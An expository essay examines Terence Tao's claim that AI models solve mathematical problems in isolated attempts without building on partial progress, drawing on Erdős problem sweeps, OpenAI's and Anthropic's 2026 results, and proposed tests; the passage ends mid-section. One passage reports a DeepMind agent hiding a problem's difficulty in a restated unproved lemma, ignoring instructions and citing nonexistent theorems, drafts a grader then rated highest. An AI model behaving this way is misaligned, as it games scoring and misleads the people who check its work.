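# Whether AI systems build up understanding or only solve isolated problems

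## Terence Tao's claim and what would count for or against it

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and produce text of their own, including mathematical proofs. By 2026 they were solving open mathematical problems, and people disagreed about how. A person who works on a hard problem for years usually learns the subject along the way, and even failed attempts inform later ones. Some mathematicians doubt that models work like this. They suspect that a model attempts each problem separately and, whether or not it succeeds, understands no more afterwards than it did before.

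Terence Tao expressed that doubt in March 2026. He is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. At the time he was using AI tools for literature searches, code and plots, and he guessed that the papers he now writes would take five times as long without them. He still used pen and paper for the hardest part of a problem.

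### Machines that jump

In *Terence Tao* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI progress on the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős had stalled after a run of quick successes. Tao thought it had, and compared the situation to a dark mountain range full of walls. Some walls are three, six or fifteen feet high and others are a mile high, but nobody knows which are which. Mathematicians light candles, draw maps and look for ledges partway up the walls that they can reach first. The AI tools are machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They sometimes jump in the wrong direction or crash, but they soon reach the tops of all the lowest walls.

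No single two-metre jump clears the fifteen-foot wall, but three jumps would, with a hold after each of the first two. Tao's complaint was that the machines do not find the holds. They "either succeed or they fail", he said, and they had been "really bad at creating partial progress". He also expected the next big advance in the models to bring a few more walls within reach, so a model that solves a harder problem than its predecessor is not necessarily evidence against him, because it may simply be jumping higher. He did not think a single unaided attempt was the right approach to problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, and had more faith in people working with very strong tools.

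Later in the same interview, Patel asked what intelligence is, if it is more than cleverness. Tao described two mathematicians working together on a problem that neither can solve. One has an idea that looks promising. They test it and it fails, so they change it and test it again. Eventually they know a good deal about what works and what doesn't, and they see a way forward. Tao then returned to the jumping machines, which he said cannot get partway up a wall, "reach some handhold, stay there", help others up to the same spot and jump again from it. He hedged this more than people who repeat it tend to, saying that the models could "mimic this a little bit" and that building up from partial progress was "still not quite there yet".

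Tao had drawn the contrast between cleverness and intelligence a few months earlier, in a December 2025 post on Mastodon. He doubted that current tools could reach genuine artificial general intelligence, and proposed the name "artificial general cleverness" for what they could reach. He meant the ability to "solve broad classes of complex problems via somewhat ad hoc means". Those means might be random, use brute force, be impossible to interpret, or turn out to be tricks from the training data. He compared the effect to a magic trick, which is less impressive once one knows how it is done. He wrote that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but not in AI tools.

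That post defines cleverness by where an answer comes from and leaves intelligence undefined. The definition is hard to use as a test because people also rely on ad hoc means. Tao told Patel that mathematicians facing a new problem begin by trying the standard methods one by one, and that models had become about as good at this as he was. But in the papers that reach the best journals, existing methods typically handle 80% of the problem, and somebody has to invent something for the rest. He found that a model's suggestions for that remaining part took more time to follow up than they saved. The picture of the two collaborators is more useful than the definition because it describes how a piece of work changes over time, which an observer can look for.

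Patel had opened the interview with a case for the jumpers. Johannes Kepler, who discovered the laws of planetary motion in the early seventeenth century, spent about twenty years trying out relations between the planets' orbits, a few of them musical, until some fitted the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Patel compared Kepler to a language model set to give more random outputs, and argued that random tries plus good data were enough for a great discovery. Tao agreed that Kepler must have run through many ideas, but said that such guessing needs an equal amount of checking. The history can also support the other side, since Kepler's first theory, which fitted the orbits around the five regular solids, missed the data by about 10%, and he worked on the same data for years before he arrived at ellipses. We can't tell from the finished laws whether the failure of the solids guided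 him or he just tried something else, and a model's finished proof will often leave the same doubt.

Tao was speaking from experience with the models of early 2026, and he reported no controlled test of how they work with a partner. In a public conversation with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, on 4 March, he said that he gave routine lemmas to a model but could not talk a problem through with it at the level he needed (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2026). He added that this might become possible.

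Part of this picture is now out of date. In September, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, which stated that models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. *Math 2.0* (2026), his lecture slides from October, describes an era of "proof abundance" in which the person typing the prompt often needs no special expertise, although most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with enormous amounts of computing. AI systems can therefore solve much harder problems than before, but whether they have begun to build up understanding is a separate question.

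His emphasis has also shifted. In October he told the journalist Graeme Green, in *Meet the 'Mozart of maths'* (2026), that AI can produce answers without any understanding of where they come from. *陶哲轩谈AI数学证明与学术界变局*, a Chinese-language summary by 地理漫游志 (2026) of his November interview on the podcast Hard Fork, reports that he compared AI to a helicopter with no windows. A hiker looking for a waterfall draws maps, turns back from dead ends and may glimpse a better waterfall on the way, while the helicopter's passengers take a photograph and go home. Tao had used a version of this image at the OpenAI event in March, so it is not a retreat from the earlier claim. But the helicopter image is about what people fail to learn when a machine gives them the answer, while the handhold image is about what the machine fails to build on. A model could get much better at building on things while its users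 still learned nothing.

### Where a model could keep what it works out

A small problem shows which parts of a model, or of the system around it, could store a discovery. The problem is to find which whole numbers are the sum of two squares. For example, 13 is (4 + 9), but 7 is not. Every current model's training data includes the answer, so this example uses a hypothetical model whose training data does not.

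A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. When someone types the question, the model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, reading the question and what it has written so far before adding the next piece. The text it can read while it works, including its own output, is called its context.

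Say the model tries small numbers and finds that 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 all fail. Each of them leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4. It then works out why. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so two squares together leave 0, 1 or 2, and never 3. That disposes of a quarter of all whole numbers. It does not finish the problem, because 21 leaves a remainder of 1 and fails as well. But 21 is 3 × 7, and both factors leave a remainder of 3, which suggests that the thing to look at next is prime factors. (It is. The full answer depends on them.)

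All this stays in the context only for the length of the session, meaning one continuous run of the model from first prompt to last output. A new session starts with the same weights but none of the earlier work. Tao told Patel, "You run a new session and it's forgotten what it just did."

An agent is a model that acts in steps with tools, such as a command line, and reads the results before it acts again. It could write a short program to list every sum of two squares below a thousand, run it and study the gaps. It could also save a file with the remainder rule, the proof, the trouble with 21 and a note to try prime factors. Such a file is an external record, as is any database or collection of proved results that outlasts the session and that later sessions can read. The next session still begins with the old weights, but once the agent opens the file, the earlier finding and dead end are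 both in its context. At the OpenAI event, Chen said the company already ran AI systems as central stores of information, and he imagined one for mathematics that would collect everybody's partial progress.

Retraining is the slowest route. If a developer puts transcripts of old sessions into the training text for its next model, the remainder rule could end up in the weights, where it would be available without a file. Tao allowed for this, guessing that one piece of work might make up 0.001% of the next generation's training data, so that "maybe eventually some of it gets absorbed".

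### Lemmas and Lean

Mathematicians would call the remainder rule a lemma, a smaller proved statement that helps to prove a larger one. Long proofs consist largely of lemmas, and a wrong one can invalidate everything that depends on it. An external record is risky for the same reason. If a note from last week contains a mistake, the mistake carries over into every later session that relies on the note.

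Lean reduces that risk. It is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) explains that such checkers let people split a problem into small pieces, solve them and put them back together with confidence that each piece is correct. For a long time, the obstacle was the labour involved. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) estimates that converting an ordinary proof into a form a computer can check takes five to ten times as long as writing it, and notes efforts to hand the conversion to AI.

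But Lean only checks whether a lemma is true, not whether it is useful, and Tao told Patel that nothing comparable to Lean exists for strategies. He thought the lack of a measure for partial progress was a deep problem, and the history of astronomy shows why. Copernicus's sun-centred system made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's earth-centred one, which Ptolemy's followers had spent a millennium patching. A correct theory can therefore look worse than a wrong one while it is still incomplete. The lack of a measure for partial progress may also help explain why models jump, if Tao is right that they do. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some test. A complete proof can be tested this way, but there is no obvious way to score a promising partial one.

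### Four claims that run together

Tao's remarks contain at least four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One reading of Tao's claim is that an AI system keeps nothing when a session ends. This is true of the model's weights until someone retrains it, but false of an agent that saves files, unless files don't count. Tao's own habits make it hard to argue that they don't. He told Patel that as a young man he would learn a clever argument, resolve to remember it, and be unable to reconstruct it six months later, which is partly why he started his blog. One could reply that a mathematician who forgets an argument still keeps some of the skill he gained by learning it. Tao seems to have had this in mind when he said that a model in a new session has "no new skills to build on related problems".

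Tao also described the machines as jumping and failing, over and over, by "trial and error and just repetition". This claim applies within a session as much as between sessions. A model may have twenty failed attempts in its context and still make the twenty-first without drawing on them.

Tao also claims that models are bad at finding intermediate stages. This problem is largely separate from memory. A model could find an excellent lemma and lose it when the session closes, or keep perfect records of lemmas that don't help prove anything further.

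The last concerns conversation, in which Tao's two mathematicians improve an idea by each responding to what the other has just said. A model might do this well during a conversation and retain nothing afterwards. It might also respond badly to people but well to a computer that runs its programs and reports the errors.

### Four signs to look for

Klowden and Tao suggest that one marker of understanding is whether a model can coherently explain and defend the creative process that led to its result. They concede that later models may pass this test, and ask whether people would then change the standard, as they did when chess programs beat the masters and when chatbots began to pass for human in conversation. It therefore seems safer to decide which observable behaviours would count as evidence before looking at any cases. The four signs below, one for each claim, are an interpretation of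 Tao's words, not a list he drew up himself.

| Sign | What would show it present | What would show it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A later session can use what an earlier one found, and loses that ability when a tester removes the record | The later session starts from exactly where the earlier one started |
| Reuse | For the same total effort, attempts that carry earlier work forward do better than fresh ones | Earlier work makes no difference, or the model repeats attempts that have already failed |
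| Useful partial progress | Before a full solution exists, the model produces a result that helps another model or a person get further | Its intermediate results are true, but nobody's next step needs them |
| Adaptation to a partner or environment | An objection or a test result changes the part of the plan it bears on | The model starts again from nothing, rewords the old plan, or gives way to an objection that is wrong |

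Retention is the easiest to establish, but a model that seems to have retained a fact may have had it in its weights all along, as any real model would with the facts about sums of two squares. The removal test in the table checks for this.

A model that learns nothing between tries is still more likely to solve a problem if it tries more times. If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ, or about 64% for fifty tries. Tao's jumping machines would therefore also succeed more often with more effort, and if a laboratory reports only the result after fifty tries, its model will seem to have built on its earlier work. Evidence against Tao's claim would be a higher chance of success on the fiftieth try than on the first. The cleanest test is a matched-budget comparison, which gives the same model the same total effort twice, once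 as separate fresh attempts and once with its earlier work carried forward. The effort has to include the time the model spends reading its old notes, or the carried-forward version gets a larger budget.

Partial progress is hard to judge from a finished proof. Anybody can cut one into lemmas, so a Lean file with a thousand of them is no evidence that the model used any of them to find the proof. It might have found the whole argument in one go and divided it up afterwards. Establishing the order of events requires logs, drafts or dated notes. A more direct test is to give the lemma to someone who is stuck. In the example, if the remainder rule and the remark about 21 are real partial progress, a second model that receives them should get to prime factors sooner than one that receives only the question.

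A test of adaptation should distinguish it from mere agreeableness. If a partner points out that 21 is not the sum of two squares although it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, a good reply keeps the remainder rule, which is still true, and looks into why 21 fails, rather than apologising and proposing something unrelated. A tester can also raise a false objection, such as that 15 is the sum of two squares, and see whether the model rejects it. For an agent, the partner may be a proof checker or a game, and the tester similarly checks whether the agent's next action depends on the last result.

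When people and models work together, the person may be the one building on earlier attempts. A mathematician who reads ten failed attempts, notices what the best three have in common and uses that to write an eleventh prompt has built on those failures, while the model has only made another attempt from a better starting point. Ordinary software can also fill this role if it sorts the attempts and passes the most promising ones back to the model. One has to know who or what recorded the attempts and chose the next step before crediting a model with any of the four signs.

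## Problems solved in a single attempt, from the Erdős list to OpenAI's October 2026 release

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online catalogue that held more than 1,200 of them by May 2026. The problems are a convenient test for AI because many take a line or two to state and nobody knows in advance which ones are easy.

### The Erdős sweeps

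Most of the evidence Tao gave Patel in March came from this catalogue. By then AI tools had helped solve about 50 of some 1,100 problems, and about 600 were still open. Almost all of the 50 had next to no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually without writing anything up. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result.

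For about a month, models solved some of these problems entirely on their own. Then the solutions stopped, and Tao said this was "not for lack of trying". He knew of three attempts to run the best models on every problem in the catalogue. These produced minor observations and turned up existing published solutions to some problems, but no new solution by AI alone. The progress that was made came from people using several tools together, for example one to propose a proof strategy and another to criticise it.

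Tao also said that in systematic studies an AI tool solves any given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time, and that the record looks better because people publicise the successes. He expected mathematicians to find a similar rate when they tried the tools on famous problems. He welcomed efforts to build standard sets of problems, so that the public would not have to rely on companies that report only their successes.

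Two months later, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) published a sweep that did report its failures, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They ran a Google DeepMind agent on the 353 Erdős problems then available in Lean. The agent solved nine (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

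The pause that Tao described was over by May, much as he had expected once the models improved. The success rate on Erdős problems had barely changed, but the two rates measure different things. A model that answers one prompt gets a single try, while the DeepMind agent could spend up to 3,000 episodes on a problem before stopping. In each episode, the model edits a draft proof and Lean checks the edits.

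### What repeated attempts can show

Repeated attempts at any list of problems will yield fewer and fewer solutions, because each pass removes some of the easier ones. The pause therefore does not show that the models learned nothing from their attempts.

A solver that never learns has the same chance, *p*, of solving a given problem on each independent try. If *p* = 0.15, the chance that it has solved the problem is 15% after one try, 80% after ten and 96% after twenty. If *p* = 0, it never solves the problem. Suppose this solver tries 600 open problems, with *p* = 0.15 for 60 of them and *p* = 0 for the other 540. It should solve nine on the first pass, or 1.5% of the list, which is in the middle of Tao's range.

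| Pass | Solvable problems left | Expected solutions | Success rate on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60 | 9.0 | 1.5% |
| 2nd | 51 | 7.7 | 1.3% |
| 5th | 31 | 4.7 | 0.8% |
| 11th | 12 | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| 20th | 3 | 0.4 | 0.08% |

By the eleventh pass, the success rate has fallen to about a fifth of what it was at the start, even though the solver's ability hasn't changed.

These numbers are invented, but the empty sweeps show that the problems on the real list must differ a great deal in difficulty. If each of the 600 problems had the same 1.5% chance of being solved in a sweep, a sweep would solve none of them only about once in 9,000 times, and three empty sweeps would be practically impossible. For the uneven list in the table, the chance of three empty sweeps in a row is under 1% after ten earlier passes and about 40% after twenty. Tao did not say how often people had already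 tried each problem with a model, so his figures are consistent with a solver that never learns, provided there had been enough earlier attempts.

They also fit a solver that does learn, if the remaining problems were far beyond it. The end of a pause doesn't show learning either, if a stronger model ended it. A sweep measures how many problems the solver can solve, but not whether its tenth try benefited from the first nine.

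### Fresh attempts against accumulated work

A matched-budget comparison could test whether a model benefits from its earlier work. Suppose a tester gives a model five separate sessions on each of the 60 solvable problems. If each session has a 15% chance of success, the model should solve 56% of them, or about 33. The tester then gives the same model another five sessions on each problem, but the model starts every session after the first by reading its notes from the earlier ones, and the reading counts towards the budget. If each set of notes adds five percentage points to the chance of success, the model should solve 77%, or about 46. If the notes are useless, it should solve about 33 again, or slightly fewer because of the time it spent reading.

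The other 540 problems, which no number of fresh attempts would solve, would be more revealing. A model that solved even a few of them with its notes would have done what Tao said the machines could not do. In practice nobody can know that *p* is exactly zero, so the tester would first need a long run of failed fresh attempts.

Notes can also do harm. If the AI takes a bad approach in the first session, its notes may carry that approach into later ones, whereas sessions without notes would at least go wrong in different ways. Starting again each time could therefore do better in the comparison, which would be good evidence for Tao's view.

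Tsoukalas and colleagues came close to running such a test. In their basic agent, several copies of a model worked on a problem separately. In their full-featured agent, the copies could also use a shared database of unfinished proofs and AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained to prove statements in Lean. After the sweep, the team gave the basic agent the nine Erdős problems that the full-featured agent had solved. It solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest. Sharing work between copies apparently saved money but was not necessary for solving these problems.

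That is weaker evidence for Tao's view than it looks. After a failed episode, each copy in the basic agent added a comment to its draft about the lessons of that episode, and the next episode started from that draft. The basic agent therefore had an external record too, and the comparison was between private notes and shared ones. The problems were ones the full-featured agent had already solved, so the basic agent could match it but never solve more. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the database from that of AlphaProof.

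The same paper has a good example of a handhold. Erdős problem 125 concerns two sets of whole numbers, those written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those written that way in base 4. The question is whether, however far one counts, at least some fixed share of the whole numbers are sums of one number from each set. In an example run in the paper, AlphaProof proved three of the agent's four intermediate statements but failed on the last, which contained most of the difficulty. The agent judged that this statement was too big and broke it up. Its new plan was to find a power of 3 and a power of 4 that almost coincide, then show that the sums leave large gaps at that scale. After a few more revisions, AlphaProof proved every piece, which showed that the answer was no.

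In this run, the agent responded to a failure by changing only the part of the plan that the failure affected, which is the fourth sign, adaptation. But this is one run, chosen because it worked. In a random sample of failed attempts, the team found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the original question in slightly different words, and it kept doing so after the team told it not to. In other drafts, it relied on nonexistent theorems that it said were in the literature.

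These drafts had the highest scores. Lean can only pass or fail a proof, so the team had used a cheaper model to rank unfinished drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty, then converted the rankings into ratings like those used in chess. The ratings were an attempt at the measure of partial progress that Tao said was missing. On the problems that the agent failed to solve, they could not be used to distinguish real progress from drafts that only looked promising.

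### Unit distances

In the same week in May, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem that mathematicians had given plenty of attention. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found that a finer grid does better. The number 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside a grid has sixteen others √65 grid steps away. Shrinking the grid so that √65 steps equal one unit gives nearly 8*n* pairs when the grid is large. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs.

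With the best choice, the count grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed power greater than 1, the count in every arrangement stays below *n* raised to that power once *n* is large. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. OpenAI explained that the original grid can be understood through the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The key ideas in the new construction come from algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in many such extensions of the whole numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

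According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the proof came from running a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. The company later had its models attempt the problem again with different amounts of computing, to measure how often they succeeded. This estimates *p* for a single problem, which is more informative than a single success. But if *p* rises with the length of a run, the model may be building on its own work during the run or may just be making more separate guesses.

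On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They included the disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, about when one algebraic object determines another, and new bounds on how densely spheres can fill space. The results also covered three more Erdős problems, numbers 146, 180 and 183. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but did not say how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

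### What OpenAI released in October

On 6 October OpenAI posted hundreds of papers by an unreleased model, and this time it also gave the number of problems attempted. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported that the 722 manuscripts form 372 sets of related results. A set can contain a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, so press totals near 370 count sets and those above 700 count manuscripts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gave 377 in November, which must be a count of sets, perhaps from a later version of the collection. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke the total down further a few days after the release.

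| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems the model attempted |
| 722 | Manuscripts |
| 372 | Sets of related manuscripts, roughly one per problem |
| About 234 (63% of sets) | Problems that OpenAI said the model had solved in full |
| About 100 (27%) | Problems solved only in special cases |
| About 156 (42%) | Sets with a complete Lean proof |
| 78 (21%) | Counterexamples |
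| 10 | Results published with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts |

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the release and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues considered such mistakes normal for mathematics at the frontier.

The release included results on about 9% of the problems, and by OpenAI's count the model fully solved about 6%. Tao had expected a success rate of 1% or 2% on famous problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, called the day unforgettable but pointed out that the model had failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried. He added that the release brought no one closer to settling whether P equals NP, the central question of his field.

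A single pass like this gives little information about *p*. If the model always solves the same 9% of the problems and never solves the rest, a second pass would add nothing. If it has a 9% chance of solving each problem, a second pass would add more than 300 results. The true number is presumably in between, and finding it would require another pass.

OpenAI said that most of these results came from a single attempt, with one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated that this equals 1 to 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) and costs $100 to $1,000. If the failures took as long as the successes, each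 set of results took closer to 32 hours.

A single attempt can involve many steps. Over three hours and millions of tokens, the model may have proved a lemma, hit a dead end and returned to the lemma with a better idea, or it may have tried a hundred unrelated approaches until one worked. The finished papers look the same either way. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues objected to OpenAI calling these compressed accounts "reasoning traces". The release shows that a model can solve hard problems without any record carried over from an earlier session, but it contains almost no evidence of what happened within a session.

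### The Unique Games proof

The result computer scientists discussed most was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *b*, in which the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as the hours on a clock do at 12.

Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 5 and the equations are *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 2, *x*₂ − *x*₃ = 1 and *x*₁ − *x*₃ = 4. The first two imply that *x*₁ − *x*₃ = 3, which contradicts the third, so no choice of values satisfies more than two of them. When some choice satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because after one picks a value for *x*₁, each equation fixes the next value uniquely, hence the name. This method becomes unreliable when a few equations have to fail and nobody knows which, because using a single bad equation makes all the values that follow from it wrong.

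Khot conjectured that if the arithmetic wraps around at a large enough number, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The conjecture matters because it settles how well computers can approximate many other problems. One is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that semidefinite programming is one of the main tools for such approximations, and that the conjecture implies it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on many problems.

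A proof has to translate a known NP-hard problem into a system of these equations. If the original problem has a solution, some choice of values must satisfy 99% of the equations, and if it has none, no choice may satisfy more than 1%. The usual approach is to write each piece of a possible solution in an error-correcting code, a long and redundant form in which comparing a few entries is enough to detect a fake.

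Researchers had tried two codes in particular, without success. The Hadamard code takes a string of 0s and 1s and records, for every possible selection of positions, whether the number of 1s in that selection is odd or even. The long code records the value of every possible yes-or-no function of the string, which makes it enormously longer. The equations also need a noise test, which compares two entries whose selections differ slightly, and a genuine codeword should nearly always pass. Hadamard codewords fail too often, because adding or removing a single position that holds a 1 switches the count between odd and even.

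Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been working towards a proof since about 2009. Her husband, Aaronson, published the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction, and that the code was neither the long code nor a known shorter variant. She was scathing about the writing, which she found unreadable without AI help. She complained that the paper listed earlier work without explaining why it applied despite known impossibility results. She asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a clear statement of what the central construction achieves, and it assembled one from claims scattered through the paper. She also thought a more natural proof might exist, using a different code.

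She then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with Astra. By the end of October she had a simpler description. She called the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk abstract quoted in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). The new code is organised as a tree and avoids the obstacles that had stopped the two older ones. She also identified two ingredients that might be useful elsewhere, a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one and a way to bound a probability with harmonic numbers. Her three-hour public lecture did not reach the soundness analysis, which shows that a fake solution cannot satisfy too many equations. Lean has checked the proof.

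Tao's explanation for the first 50 Erdős problems, that hardly anyone had tried them, doesn't apply to the Unique Games conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, began receiving messages on 11 September about a rumoured proof by OpenAI, urging him to publish anything he had. Three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result before the release.

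### Known techniques and new ones

In March, Tao hadn't yet seen a model invent something where the standard methods fail. In the Unique Games proof, a model did. Experts understood in detail why the known codes failed, and the model produced a code that works. Unless somebody finds the same code in an older paper, the claim that AI can only recombine known techniques is false.

A weaker version of the claim is harder to refute, because almost any proof looks like a combination of familiar parts once somebody has understood it. Within a month, Moshkovitz's account changed from "alien craziness" to a known code with a known kind of test. Other results in the release fall somewhere between these two descriptions. Aaronson noted that a new method for multiplying *n*-by-*n* matrices, which needs about *n*^(9/4) steps, takes a completely different approach from its predecessors. The unit distance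 proof from May brought tools from one established field into another. But people who count reliance on known ideas against the models would have to count it against most human mathematics too, and against Kepler, who didn't invent the ellipse he used to describe planetary orbits.

In an update to his post, Aaronson wrote that once mathematicians understood the "clever new ideas" in all 372 sets of results, they would be able to do all sorts of new things with them. If so, the papers contain partial progress for human readers, regardless of what the model itself built on.

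An AI system that solves a problem in a single attempt, without building on earlier work, could still produce something original. Tao's definition of cleverness allows for ad hoc means that are impossible to interpret, and Moshkovitz's reaction to the Unique Games paper on the first night came close to that description. She and her colleagues have since found a structure in the proof that they can explain to others, so the description no longer fits. But the proof's structure doesn't show how the model found it, and the search could have been disorderly.

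The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture illustrates how little we can learn about an AI system from a problem it hasn't solved. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers cannot be vastly faster than ordinary ones on most inputs. It was missing from the October release, and Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried it and failed. A month later the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, obtained with an internal Claude model and the company's own research harness, the software that organises the model's work. Perhaps the harness let the model accumulate partial results, or perhaps this model could solve harder problems in a single attempt. Aaronson said he did not know how much the harness had contributed, and nobody else can tell unless the same model is run on the same budget without the harness.

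### Results that use other results

Some of the October papers depend on one another. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues found that the 62-page paper relies on two other new theorems from the same release. The finished paper doesn't show whether the model chose those theorems as intermediate steps, which would be what Tao described, or a researcher noticed that they would help and put them into the prompt.

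The quasi-Riemann theorem is a clearer case of a useful intermediate result. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip of the complex plane with real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver that narrows further up the strip. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none have a real part below 1/8, so a quarter of the strip is empty. The usual estimate for the number of primes below *x* is therefore off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The theorem also covers the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had long obstructed number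 theorists.

Lean has checked this proof too. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues quoted the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" and said that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. Four other papers in the release cite the result, and mathematicians outside OpenAI began to build on it within days.

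An AI system had made excellent, useful partial progress on the most famous problem in mathematics. But the result is a poor example of what a single attempt can do. OpenAI stated that it did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues took to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

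## Searches by teams of agents on the zeta function and the Navier–Stokes equations

Two months before OpenAI released the quasi-Riemann theorem, the AI company Anthropic announced another new bound on the zeros of the zeta function. Dozens of copies of its model Claude had worked on the problem to find the proof. Anthropic published logs of the search with a timestamp on every message, so in this case readers can see which ideas came first and which later ones depended on them.

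### A bound on the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on the centre line of the strip. Mathematicians haven't proved this, but they have proved that at least a fixed share of the zeros lie there, counting up to greater and greater heights. Over the decades they had raised the proven share to 41.6%. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

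This bound concerns how many zeros are exactly on the line, whereas the quasi-Riemann theorem limits how far from it a zero can be. The bound isn't a step towards the full hypothesis. Howlett explains in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that even a bound of 100% would leave room for exceptions. Similarly, the proportion of whole numbers that are square tends to 0%, although there are infinitely many squares. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Howlett that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

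Claude's proof combines two lines of earlier work. The first began in 1973, when Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed along the line, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed how to use these techniques without that assumption. The second is Bombieri's 2000 paper on the Weil form, which assigns a number to each function in a large class. One can compute this number either from the zeros or from the prime numbers alone.

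For a finite collection of functions, the Weil form becomes a matrix, and one can count the independent directions in which it is positive or negative. A zero on the line adds at most one positive direction. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side at the same height, and each pair adds at most one positive and one negative direction. Suppose a stretch of the strip contains 100 zeros, and a calculation with primes shows that the matrix has at least 75 positive directions. If *k* of the zeros are on the line, the others form (100 − *k*)/2 pairs, so the matrix has at most *k* + (100 − *k*)/2 positive directions. This total can reach 75 only if *k* is at least 50, so at least half of the zeros must be on the line, a result Claude reached first.

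### What the second run took from the first

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. In the first run Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. About ten days later Sumner told it to try again. This time Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, separate instances of the model that each worked on one task. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and tested their claims against known zeros. The two runs together produced 31 million output tokens.

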